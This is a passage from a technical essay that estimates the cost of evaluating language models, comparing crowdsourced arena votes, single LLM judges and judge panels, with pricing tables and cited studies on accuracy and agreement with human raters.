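A more basic problem is that the price per vote leaves out the workers' pay. Ni and colleagues took their 5 cents from Amazon Mechanical Turk's price list, where it is the surcharge for restricting a task to workers with a Facebook account (listed as "Facebook Account Holder"). The customer sets the worker's pay separately, and Amazon adds a fee of 20% of that pay, with a minimum of 1 cent.

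If a worker earned 5 cents per vote, the customer would also pay 1 cent in fees and 5 cents for the Facebook restriction, for a total of 11 cents. At that price, 8,000 votes would cost $880 and 57,700 votes about $6,350, excluding generation costs. This pay is very low, since a worker who spent one minute on each vote would earn $3 an hour.

The estimate thus assumes too many votes and too low a price per vote, and the two errors partly cancel. $2,936 is therefore a poor figure to quote for the cost of an arena, though it happens to fall within the range that more careful assumptions give. Nobody can now buy votes at those prices, because the marketplace closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026).

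### What votes would cost at a realistic wage

A better estimate starts from how long each judgment takes. To check the quality of their visitors' votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students at Berkeley judge a sample of the same comparisons. The students saw the prompts and answers without the models' names and checked facts with a search engine. Each comparison took them three to five minutes on average, so 8,000 comparisons would take 400 to 667 hours.

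Mercor, which recruits experts to grade AI output, charges laboratories $60 to $200 an hour, according to *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, a report by the investment-research firm Sacra. The table shows what the 8,000 votes for the 65th model would cost at several hourly rates. The $15 and $40 wages are assumptions, as is the time of one minute per vote.

| Who votes | Time per vote | Hourly rate | Cost per vote | 8,000 votes |
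|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues' assumption | – | – | $0.05 | $400 |
| Casual voter | 1 minute | $15 | $0.25 | $2,000 |
| Careful voter | 3 minutes | $40 | $2.00 | $16,000 |
| Careful voter | 5 minutes | $40 | $3.33 | $26,667 |
| Expert, lowest rate | 3 minutes | $60 | $3.00 | $24,000 |
| Expert, highest rate | 5 minutes | $200 | $16.67 | $133,333 |

Ranking all 64 models takes 32 times as many votes, which would cost $64,000 with casual voters and $512,000 with careful ones at $2 per vote. The voters' time costs more than the $416 the example allows for generation, except at Ni and colleagues' 5 cents.

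The votes in these rows differ in quality, because careful voters catch mistakes that casual ones miss. In the Berkeley check, the arena's visitors agreed with an expert on 73% to 83% of comparisons. The two experts agreed with each other on 90% of comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-13B, and on 79% of those between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

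An evaluator who hires experts could therefore use somewhat fewer votes. But expert votes in the table cost at least 12 times as much as casual ones, and the gap in agreement looks too small to make up for that on everyday prompts. Experts are easier to justify in medicine or law, where a casual visitor may not be able to tell which answer is right.

### Who pays for an arena

If each vote took a minute, Chatbot Arena's first 243,329 votes represent about 4,055 hours of unpaid work. In return, visitors got free use of more than 50 models, which Chiang and colleagues thought gave people a reason to take part. An arena that offered only cheap models to save money would probably attract fewer voters, and it couldn't rank the expensive models.

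Sponsors funded the arena at first. Chiang and colleagues thank Kaggle, the university MBZUAI, the investment firm a16z, Together AI, Anyscale and Hugging Face for sponsorship. They also thank ten other companies for partial support, including Microsoft and Google, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

The project became a company in the spring of 2025 and launched a paid service, AI Evaluations, on September 16, 2025. Model developers and other businesses pay for evaluations by Arena's visitors. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that they also get samples of the underlying feedback to check the results. By January 2026, customers were spending at an annual rate of more than $30 million. The company raised another $150 million that month, partly to cover the cost of running the site.

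In June 2026, Arena's *$100M in eight months* announced that annualized revenue had passed $100 million. That figure projects the current pace of sales over a whole year, so Arena may not yet have earned that much. Constantin (2026) points out in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that customers pay for what they use and have no subscription, so the income could fall quickly. According to Sacra, charges depend on the number of comparisons, votes and prompts.

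The developers whose models Arena ranks are now among its main sources of income. A company that wants its model on the public leaderboard still pays nothing for the votes, but other customers' payments help keep the site running.

Yupp, a rival site, paid visitors for their feedback in credits they could exchange for cash. It closed in March 2026. One closure is little evidence of whether an arena can afford to pay its voters, but no arena that pays voters has yet matched Arena's revenue.

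### How many votes Arena has collected

Published totals for Arena differ by a factor of eight. Constantin put the number of comparisons at more than 10 million in June 2026. On the same day, Arena reported more than 82 million votes and more than 10 million monthly users. Arena is the better source for its own total, and Constantin may have confused votes with users.

The 82 million can't all be votes on written answers, because Arena's text leaderboard had only 9.2 million votes five months later. The company also runs leaderboards for images, video, web development and search, which presumably account for much of the rest. Arena may also have changed what it counts. Contrary Research gives a total of just over 3.5 million votes in September 2025, so reaching 82 million by the following June would mean more than twentyfold growth in nine months.

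The text leaderboard's vote count is the right one for estimating the cost of ranking chat models. It has 9,241,799 votes on 427 models, which is about 21,600 per model if each vote counts once and 43,300 if each vote counts for both models. Both figures are more than four times their January 2024 equivalents.

### Whether old votes stay valid

An arena can add a model with 8,000 new votes only if the old votes remain usable. If it had to start again each time, ranking 65 models would take 260,000 new votes, 32.5 times as many. New evidence suggests that most old votes do remain usable, with one important exception.

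Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1,260,967 Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed, so that model updates couldn't cause a shift in the verdicts. For the same pair, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. The share rose in each of 14 pairs with many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

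Voters became harder to please over time. Chen and colleagues found that individual voters grew stricter, and that people who joined later were stricter from their first recorded vote. This trend remained after they accounted for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts. They attribute it to people's standards rising as they get used to better models.

The ranking still held steady. Among votes that picked a winner in 2024, the stronger model's share changed by an estimated 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13. An old vote for model A over model B is therefore still good evidence that people prefer A. The data end in August 2024, however, so this may no longer hold. Old votes also reflect old prompts, and visitors who now bring harder coding problems, for example, might rank the same two models differently.

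Verdicts on whether an answer is good enough are the exception. A model that 15% of voters rejected in 2023 may be as good as one that 23% rejected in 2024, so an arena can't combine such figures from different years without correcting them.

Stricter voters also make old models more expensive to evaluate. The extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for a winner, while the share of ties stayed the same, so 100 votes in the 14 pairs produced about eight fewer decisive results than before. Across the whole site, "both are bad" rose only from 19.4% of votes in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024, because better models had joined and largely offset the voters' higher standards.

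To correct for voters becoming stricter, Chen and colleagues estimated the change each month from pairs that did not include the model in question, then subtracted it from the model's own results. This reduced the average upward trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The method needs a steady supply of new votes on models that never change, so to compare rejection rates across years, an arena has to keep paying for answers from models that few people still use.

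## Counting and pricing a single-judge benchmark

A single-judge benchmark has a fixed list of questions, so an evaluator can work out the number of judge calls before paying for any. That number depends on whether the judge scores each answer on its own, compares it with a baseline answer, or compares the answers of every pair of models.

### Judge calls in each layout

Scoring each answer on its own takes one judge call per model per question, or nk calls for n models and k questions. Comparing each answer with a baseline answer also takes nk calls, or 2nk if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

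When the judge compares all the models with one another, each of the n models has n − 1 opponents. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is half that product. The judge has to compare each pair on all k questions:

calls for all pairs = k × n × (n − 1) / 2

Gao and colleagues give twice this number because they treat the order swap as essential.

Evaluating a new model takes k calls if the judge scores each answer alone or compares it once with a baseline, and nk calls if the judge compares the model with every existing one. The table applies these formulas to the running example at gpt-6-astra's prices. A call that scores a single answer costs 1.9 cents, while one that compares two answers costs 2.4 cents, because the judge reads 900 tokens for the first and 1,400 for the second.

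| Layout | Calls for 64 models | Judging cost | Calls for the 65th | Judging cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score each answer alone | 6,400 | $121.60 | 100 | $1.90 |
| Compare with a baseline | 6,400 | $153.60 | 100 | $2.40 |
| Compare with a baseline, order swap | 12,800 | $307.20 | 200 | $4.80 |
| Compare all pairs | 201,600 | $4,838.40 | 6,400 | $153.60 |
| Compare all pairs, order swap | 403,200 | $9,676.80 | 12,800 | $307.20 |

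These figures leave out generation, which costs the same in every layout except for the one-off baseline answers.

In the all-pairs layout, each new model costs more to judge than the one before. Without an order swap, the 129th model would need 12,800 calls, twice as many as the 65th.

### What the baseline layout gives up

If an evaluator compares each model only with a baseline, she has to infer how any two models compare from their results against it. This works poorly when both models are much stronger or much weaker than the baseline.

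Suppose model A beats the baseline on 95 of 100 questions and model B on 96. Their odds of winning are 19 to 1 and 24 to 1, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that B would beat A in about 56% of direct comparisons. If the baseline were as strong as A, B would win about 56 of 100 questions against it and A 50, a gap of six wins instead of one. The information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a win. This product falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.0475 at p = 0.95. With the weak baseline, the evaluator would need about six times as many questions to detect the difference equally well.

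Baselines become weak as new models improve. In the running example, replacing the baseline costs $2.60 to generate the new one's answers and $153.60 to judge all 64 models against them.

Gao and colleagues measured the loss by ranking 18 models both ways and comparing the results with Chatbot Arena's ranking. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. On the 500 questions of Arena-Hard, a benchmark built from difficult Chatbot Arena prompts, the results were:

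| Judge | All pairs | Baseline only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.944 | 0.953 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.938 | 0.928 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.934 | 0.899 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.744 | 0.737 |

With an order swap, comparing 18 models on 500 questions takes 153,000 calls in the all-pairs layout and 18,000 in the baseline layout. A strong judge performs almost as well with the baseline layout, at least when the models differ widely in quality. Llama-3.1-70B's performance as a judge drops more, and it dropped by a similar amount on the easier questions of another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

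An evaluator with money left over can add questions or add opponents on the existing questions. Gao and colleagues held the number of judge calls fixed and found that rankings matched Chatbot Arena's better with more questions and fewer comparisons on each. But they did not count the cost of generating answers to the new questions. Adding 100 questions to the running example costs about $320 for the 64 models, while adding a second baseline on the existing questions costs about $156. More questions may still be the better use of the money, but their advantage is smaller than it appears when only judge calls are counted.

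### What three early benchmarks cost

LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), from the group that started Chatbot Arena, lists the cost of judging one model on MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard. MT-Bench scores both turns of 80 conversations, for 160 judgments. AlpacaEval compares a model with a baseline on 805 instructions. Arena-Hard makes 500 comparisons with a baseline, each in both orders.

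| Benchmark | Judgments per model | Price per model | Price per judgment | Model pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 160 | $10 | 6.3 cents | 22.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | $10 | 1.2 cents | 83.2% |
| Arena-Hard | 1,000 | $25 | 2.5 cents | 87.4% |

The last column gives the share of pairs among 20 models that each benchmark separated, meaning that the two models' 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval cost the same per model, but MT-Bench separated only about 43 of the 190 pairs and AlpacaEval about 158. The cost of judging all 20 models, divided by the number of separated pairs, was $4.65 on MT-Bench, $3.01 on Arena-Hard and $1.27 on AlpacaEval.

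AlpacaEval's lead depends on a price that its developers did not supply. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (Salinas, Swelam and Hutter, 2025) instead uses Ni and colleagues' estimate of $24 per model. At that price, AlpacaEval cost $3.04 per separated pair, about the same as Arena-Hard. Arena-Hard's price is also uncertain, since *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) later put it at $20.

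The $25 figure is plausible for judging alone. At the prices of the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, a call with 1,200 input tokens and 430 output tokens would have cost 2.5 cents, or $25 for a thousand. The judge wrote a fair amount because it was instructed to answer the question itself before comparing the two answers. A thousand calls of that size would now cost about $34 with gpt-6-astra and 34 cents with gpt-6-luna, without hidden reasoning.

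Arena-Hard also had a one-off cost for choosing its questions. GPT-4 Turbo rated prompts from a pool of 200,000 on seven criteria, such as specificity and complexity, and Li and colleagues estimate that this cost about $500. They estimate that using Llama-3-70B instead would cost $45, and they found that it improved the benchmark by a similar amount. They calculated the $500 estimate by multiplying 200,000 prompts by 250 tokens each and by the input price. This seems to omit the rating instructions, which are longer than 250 tokens, and the explanations that GPT-4 Turbo had to write, so the real cost was probably higher. It was still small compared with the more than $120,000 that they report for writing GPQA's 500 multiple-choice questions.

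### A search for cheaper judges

Newer studies tend to give prices per 1,000 judgments, which makes judges easier to compare across benchmarks. Salinas and colleagues used such prices to search for the best combination of judge model, prompt and settings. They combined seven open-weight models with 80 prompts and four levels of randomness, each with and without averaging both answer orders, for 4,480 configurations.

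Salinas and colleagues tested configurations in three rounds to avoid spending money on poor ones: all 4,480 on 400 human-judged comparisons, the best 1,200 on 1,200 comparisons, and the best 400 on 3,548. This took about 4.65 million judgments. At 0.6 seconds per judgment on a GPU that rented for $2.79 an hour, the search cost about $2,160.

They also saved money by measuring how often a judge agreed with people on single comparisons, instead of how well its final ranking matched Chatbot Arena's. With 6,500 judgments, a judge with 72 billion parameters agreed with people 50% of the time and one with 32 billion agreed 48% of the time, each with an error of 0.6 points. That was enough to tell the two apart, while their rankings were too noisy to show which judge was better.

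Salinas and colleagues compare their search with testing all 4,480 configurations by the methods of AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard, which they say would cost over $2 million. That figure is based on GPT-4 Turbo's price for every judge, although the judges in the search cost far less. If each of those judges had compared 20 models with a baseline on 500 questions, the total would have been about $21,000. The search method therefore cut the cost by roughly a factor of ten, and most of the thousandfold difference in the paper's title comes from using cheaper judges.

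The winning configurations did well for their price. The table shows their agreement with people on 3,000 new comparisons, where guessing would give 33%.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Cost per 1,000 judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the longer answer | 42% | – |
| JudgeLM-7B, a model trained for judging | 42% | $8.60 |
| Best small judge (under 10 billion parameters) | 45% | $0.21 |
| Best medium judge (under 32 billion) | 47% | $0.48 |
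| Best large judge (under 72 billion) | 49% | $0.48 |
| GPT-4o mini with Arena-Hard's prompt | 50% | $1.20 |

The large judge nearly matched GPT-4o mini at 40% of the cost. When Salinas and colleagues ranked 20 models on Arena-Hard's questions, the medium judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with Chatbot Arena's, against 0.90 for the original GPT-4 Turbo judge, but the difference was smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. Salinas and colleagues put the cost of the original judge at $50 per 1,000 questions, or $25 per 1,000 calls, because Arena-Hard uses two calls per question.

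The choice of model mattered most, followed closely by the format of the verdict. Asking for a score from 0 to 10 for each answer worked best. Asking the judge to explain its verdict or to answer the question itself lowered agreement and added output that the evaluator pays for. In the running example, shortening the verdict from 200 tokens to 10 would cut the cost of judging the 65th model from $2.40 to $1.45. The search did not include reasoning models, so this result may not apply to them.

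Arena-Hard's judge chooses among five verdicts, from "much better" to "much worse". Gao and colleagues also found that asking a judge only to pick the winner gave rankings closer to Chatbot Arena's in most of their tests. When Llama-3.1-70B judged all pairs on Arena-Hard's questions, the correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.934 with two verdicts and 0.841 with five.

### Rubrics and reasoning

Many evaluators now give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria that an answer should meet. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared the cost of several judges on nine sets of human-graded answers. Each judge made 5,003 judgments, each of one answer against one criterion.

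The cheapest judges in the study were decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. One of them, Jev, cost $0.013 per 1,000 judgments, and Perplexity's Decider cost slightly less. The table gives approximate costs per 1,000 judgments for three ordinary language models under different conditions. The last column gives the cost of replacing each with a more expensive model from the same company.

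| Judge | One criterion per call | Whole rubric per call | One criterion, high reasoning effort | One criterion, higher-priced model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.37 | $0.20 | $0.46 | $2.95 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.84 | $0.68 | $1.18 | $0.85 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $4.11 | $2.30 | $8.54 | $12.45 |

Judging one criterion at a time took almost five times as many calls as judging whole rubrics, but cost only about 1.8 times as much with Luna and Gemini. Either way, the judge has to generate reasoning and an explanation for every criterion, so separate calls mainly add repeated copies of the instructions and the answer. Rao and Callison-Burch still used separate calls for their main results, because when a judge reads the whole rubric, its verdict on one criterion may affect its verdicts on the others.

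The running example shows the same pattern. Suppose gpt-6-astra scores 100 answers on five criteria. Separate calls would cost 500 × 1.9 cents, or $9.50. Judging all five criteria together might take 1,100 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per answer, or $6.10 for all 100 answers. Scoring the criteria separately would therefore take five times as many calls but cost only about 1.6 times as much.

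Reasoning explains much of the cost gap between Luna and Gemini. On the seven datasets that used graded scales, Luna used about 90 reasoning tokens per judgment, Gemini about 680 and DeepSeek about 810. Gemini's price per token was also more than three times Luna's. DeepSeek cost far less than Gemini despite using more reasoning tokens, because its price per token was much lower.

A higher price often came with no measurable improvement in accuracy. In 27 comparisons with the three language models in the table's first column, Jev was significantly more accurate in four and significantly less accurate in four. The largest exception was a set of essays by English learners, on which Gemini matched the human grade 29.8% of the time and Jev 13.4%. The inexpensive Decider reached 47.1%.

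For questions with a correct answer, an evaluator may be able to pay for the reasoning once instead of in every call. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgments with the normal prompt, in 6 when it had to solve the problem first, and in 3 when the prompt included a solution it had written separately. In the running example, writing 100 such solutions and adding them to 6,400 judge calls would cost about $35. Using 2,000 hidden reasoning tokens in every call would add $640.

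### Long answers and long conversations

Long answers raise both generation and judging costs. If the 65th model writes 2,000 tokens per answer instead of 500, its generation cost rises from $2.60 to $10.10 and its judging cost from $2.40 to $3.90. A baseline that writes 2,000 tokens per answer raises costs more, adding $96 to the cost of judging the first 64 models, because its answers are part of every judge call. A rise in input tokens per call while the number of calls stays the same is a sign of longer answers.

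Longer answers can also raise a model's score, so developers have little reason to avoid them. LMSYS told GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, which lengthened its average answer from 328 tokens to 421. The model's win rate against the baseline rose from 23.2% to 29.9% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and from 28.0% to 40.8% with Claude 3 Opus.

Conversations add to the cost because the judge needs the earlier turns to understand the latest one. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes misidentified a model's previous answer when they put the two turns of an MT-Bench conversation in separate prompts. Showing GPT-4 the full conversation greatly reduced the problem.

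Chhabra, Medrano and Verma (2026) give a real example from technical support in *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems*. Their judge reads the customer's case, the conversation so far, the retrieved documents and the latest answer, and scores the answer on eight criteria in one call. A typical call has 3,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens. At the GPT-4.1 prices they assume, each call costs 1.4 cents, so judging 469 turns costs about $6.60.

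Chhabra and colleagues describe this cost as proportional to the number of turns. That is reasonable for short conversations like theirs, but the cost of longer ones grows faster than the number of turns because each turn adds to the history. If every turn added 600 tokens and gpt-6-astra judged each one with the full history, a ten-turn conversation would cost 46 cents to judge and a 20-turn conversation $1.52, more than three times as much. Caching would lower both figures, as it does for coding agents.

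### Why the bill can exceed the estimate

Rao and Callison-Burch's software estimated that DeepSeek's judgments would cost $3.14, but the actual bill was $4.18, a third more. The researchers bought access through OpenRouter, a service that spread their requests over several companies running the model at different prices, while the software priced most requests at DeepSeek's own rates. For Luna and Gemini, which they did not buy through OpenRouter, costs calculated from list prices matched the recorded costs exactly.

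The bill was between 1.23 and 1.46 times the estimate, depending on the dataset, so a fixed safety margin would not have solved the problem. When the researchers switched to whole-rubric calls, OpenRouter used a different mix of companies and charged 1.70 times DeepSeek's list price. That may partly explain why the switch saved less with DeepSeek than with the other judges.

Caching can also make an estimate too low. OpenAI charges $0.20 per million ordinary input tokens for GPT-5.6 Luna, but $0.25 per million for tokens it stores for later use. An evaluator who budgets only for the discount on reading stored tokens will miss this higher rate. The safest approach is to save the cost the provider reports with each response and, if the reseller allows it, to specify which company runs the model.

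### Failures that look like results

Replacing the judge can reveal favoritism toward its own family, but scores can also change for other reasons. When LMSYS replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus as Arena-Hard's judge, the scores of three Claude models rose by 11 to 17 points, but those of two unrelated models, Yi-34B and Starling-7B, rose by 22 to 24. Arena-Hard's baseline was an early version of GPT-4, and a judge that rates the baseline's answers lower will raise other models' scores, whether or not they belong to its family. Agreement with Chatbot Arena fell from 89.1% to 66.7%, so Claude 3 Opus was the worse judge for this benchmark, whatever caused the higher scores.

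An evaluator should therefore check whether scores rise more for models from the judge's own family than for other models. In the running example, a second judge priced like gpt-6-astra could compare 20 answers from each of the 64 models with the baseline for $30.72.

A company that withdraws a judge model usually announces it, and calls to the old model stop working. An update under the same model name is harder to notice. Most of the judges in Rao and Callison-Burch's study had names that did not specify a version, so later requests might reach a different model. An evaluator can check for such changes by having the judge repeat the same 100 stored comparisons every month, at a cost of $2.40.

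Some verdicts will change between runs even if the judge has not. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same verdict on only 71 of 82 judgments when Rao and Callison-Burch ran them twice. Overall scores vary less. LMSYS had GPT-4 Turbo judge one model's answers three times and got scores of 22.75, 22.93 and 23.05. The evaluator should repeat the check a few times at the start to learn how much the overall score normally varies, and investigate only larger changes.

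Software can also record a failed call as a verdict. DeepSeek returned nine empty responses in Rao and Callison-Burch's main run, and for three of them the software recorded that the answer had not met the criterion. Three errors in 5,003 judgments hardly matter, but if a service failed more often on long answers, such errors would lower the scores of the models that write them.

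## Counting and pricing a fixed panel of judges

Adding judges to a panel raises only the judging cost. If J judges each see every answer once, they make n × k × J calls. With G as the cost of generating all the answers and C as the cost of having one judge grade them,

total cost = G + J × C

If the judges have different prices, the sum of their separate costs replaces J × C.

### What each extra judge adds

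In the running example, generating the 64 models' answers costs $166.40 and one judge priced like gpt-6-astra costs $153.60, for a total of $320. Three such judges make 19,200 calls for $460.80, which raises the total to $627.20, or 1.96 times the total with one judge.

The increase is smaller when generation makes up more of the bill. The table shows the total cost of adding the 65th model at different prices.

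| 65th model priced like | Judges priced like | One judge | Three judges | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | gpt-6-luna | $2.62 | $2.67 | 1.02 |
| gpt-6-astra | gpt-6-astra | $5.00 | $9.80 | 1.96 |
| gpt-6-luna | gpt-6-astra | $2.43 | $7.23 | 2.98 |

The evaluator can check all J judges against the same 300 human verdicts, which cost $600 in the earlier illustration. Each extra judge adds only 300 calls, or $7.20 at gpt-6-astra's prices, so checking J judges also costs less than J times as much as checking one.

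On the other hand, a panel has more models that a company can retire. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* gives October 7, 2027, one year after the small model's release, as its earliest retirement date. If three judges lasted a year each and their retirements were evenly spaced, the evaluator would have to replace one every four months. Each replacement would have to grade all the stored answers, but the other two judges' verdicts would remain usable.

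### Why a panel can cost less than one judge

A panel always costs more than any one of its members, but it can cost much less than a single expensive judge. People who disagree about whether panels cost more or less are often making these two different comparisons.

The best-known claim that a panel saves money comes from Verga and colleagues, whose 2024 panel consisted of Command R, Haiku and GPT-3.5. They put the combined price of the three at $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, against $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo thus cost 8 times as much for input and 7.1 times as much for output. The call in the running example, with 1,400 input and 200 output tokens, would have cost 0.26 cents for all three judges and 2 cents for GPT-4 Turbo, a ratio of 7.7.

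GPT-3.5 alone would have cost 0.1 cents for the same call, a twentieth of GPT-4 Turbo's price. The panel cost 2.6 times as much as GPT-3.5. The saving over GPT-4 Turbo came entirely from using small models, and paying for three of them reduced it. The panel was worth its price only if it judged better than its best member.

### How well the 2024 panel judged

Verga and colleagues ran six tests. In five, the judges saw a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and decided whether the model was right. Annotators at Cohere, which makes Command R, supplied the human verdicts. Only the sixth test used open-ended requests. The judges compared answers to Arena-Hard's 500 prompts with baseline answers, and the researchers checked the resulting ranking against Chatbot Arena's.

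The first three columns below show agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa, on three sets of factual questions. The last column shows Kendall's tau for the Arena-Hard ranking. Tau is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.667 |
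| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.676 |
| Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.722 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.730 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.778 |

The panel beat GPT-4 in every column, but so did Haiku and GPT-3.5 on their own. On the factual questions, the panel's lead over its best member was at most 0.014, and Haiku alone did slightly better on HotpotQA. The panel gained most on the open-ended ranking, though the evidence there is thin. The correlations are consistent with a ranking of nine models, which would mean the panel put four of the 36 pairs in the wrong order, Haiku five and GPT-4 six.

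GPT-4 also did badly partly because of its prompt. When Verga and colleagues told it not to "overthink", its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725 without extra calls. The same instruction made GPT-3.5 a much worse judge, so anyone using a panel may have to write and test a separate prompt for each model.

The panel's errors varied less from model to model than those of its members. Verga and colleagues compared the accuracy that each judge gave the tested models with the accuracy that people gave them. The gaps had a standard deviation of 2.2 for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5. This variation matters for a leaderboard because the ranking can change when a judge overrates some models but not when it overrates all of them equally.

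### The same idea at late 2026 prices

Small judges have become much cheaper since 2024. For prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 5.5 costs the same as GPT-6 Luna, $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. The mid-priced GPT-6 Sol costs $2 and $10 (Franzen, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, at the top of OpenAI's range, costs $8 and $40 (ModelIndex.ai, *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed*, 2026).

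The table shows the cost of 100 comparisons for the 65th model, assuming that the third small judge comes from another company and costs the same as the other two. The last column adds $2.60 for the model's answers.

| Judge or panel | Judging cost | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One small judge | 2.4 cents | $2.62 |
| Three small judges | 7.2 cents | $2.67 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 48 cents | $3.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96 cents | $3.56 |
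| GPT-6.2 Astra | $1.92 | $4.52 |
| Three judges priced like GPT-6.2 Astra | $5.76 | $8.36 |

Judging with the small panel now costs 27 times less than with the strongest single judge, compared with seven to eight times less in 2024. But when generation costs are included, the small panel reduces the total by only 41%.

Two small judges with the same list price can cost different amounts. The programmer Simon Willison notes in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (Willison, 2026) that users can't turn off the model's reasoning. If Haiku 5.5 wrote 800 reasoning tokens before each verdict, its 100 comparisons would cost 6.4 cents, compared with 2.4 cents for a judge that didn't reason. It also splits text into more tokens than Haiku 4.5 did, about 25% more in Willison's test and 30% by Anthropic's estimate, so a budget based on the older model's token counts would be too small. Even with both effects,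 the panel would cost less than GPT-6.2 Astra. Each of the three small judges would have to write more than 12,000 reasoning tokens per call for their combined cost to match one GPT-6.2 Astra call without reasoning.

It is less clear that today's small models judge as well, relative to the strongest ones, as the small models of 2024 did.

### A strong panel and a cheap one on the same answers

*AsymmetryZero* (Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) used two five-judge panels to grade the same work. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, attempted 75 tasks, mostly in science and mathematics. Each task came with a list of criteria. The judges voted pass or fail on the criteria that needed judgment, and the majority decided. The strong panel used large open-weight models such as DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5, and the cheap panel used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

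| Result per criterion | Strong panel | Cheap panel |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of all five judges | $0.064 | $0.0019 |
| Tokens used by all five judges | 28,400 | 11,200 |
| Unanimous verdicts | 73% | 37% |
| One judge dissented | 18% | 32% |
| Votes split 3–2 | 9% | 31% |

The cheap panel cost about 3% as much as the strong one, because the strong judges used 2.5 times as many tokens and each of their tokens cost about 13 times as much. The paper's abstract gives 4.2–5.6%, which doesn't match its cost table.

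Looram and colleagues concluded that the cheap panel could not replace the strong one. The panels' majority verdicts disagreed on about one criterion in six, and nearly a third of the cheap panel's verdicts would have changed if one judge in the majority had voted the other way. Most of these disagreements disappeared in the task scores, with 70–87% of tasks getting the same score from both panels. But the remaining differences affected some models more than others, which can change a ranking. The cheap panel lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall score from 49.6% to 37.3% but raised GPT-5.4's slightly, from 14.7% to 15.0%.

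No people graded the criteria, so the study can't establish which panel was right when they disagreed. Each panel gave 429 verdicts, which cost about $27 with the strong judges and 82 cents with the cheap ones. A laboratory that runs such an evaluation once has little reason to accept noisier verdicts to save $26, but one that runs it several times a day might find the saving worthwhile.

A single strong judge would have been a useful third option. Judging by the vote splits, an average member of the strong panel agreed with that panel's majority on about 93% of criteria, while the cheap panel's majority agreed with it on 84%. The 93% figure is somewhat inflated because each judge's own vote counts toward the majority. A single strong judge cost about 1.3 cents per criterion, a fifth of the strong panel's price and nearly seven times the cheap panel's.

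### How many judges, and which ones

Adding judges eventually stops helping. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied the size of a jury from one to nine, drawing its members from ten models, and compared its scores with those of human experts on summaries and on answers based on retrieved documents. Agreement improved until the jury had about five to eight members, then fell slightly. The software selected the judges it predicted would be most reliable for each text, so the judges added last were those it predicted would be least reliable. A fixed panel may stop improving at a different size, and sooner if its judges share errors, as the nine in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* did despite coming from seven model families.

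The choice of members matters as well as their number. In *Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026), juries reviewed database queries written by language models and accepted a query only if every member approved it. Under this rule, adding a judge can only make the jury stricter, so the jury accepts fewer wrong queries but may also reject more correct ones. Ullah and Serwadda formed every possible jury from six models and found that juries of the same size could perform quite differently.

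Testing many panels costs no more than testing the largest one. Six models can form 63 panels. The six models need 2,952 calls to judge all 492 queries in the study, and the stored verdicts are enough to work out every panel's decision. An evaluator can test every panel this way on a few hundred human-judged comparisons, then pay only for the best one to judge the full leaderboard.

### Where the variation in scores comes from

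The designs so far have every judge grade every answer. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, instead divide the questions among the judges, so that a panel needs no more calls than a single judge. Their argument starts by splitting each score into five parts:

score = model's average + question effect + answer effect + judge offset + remainder

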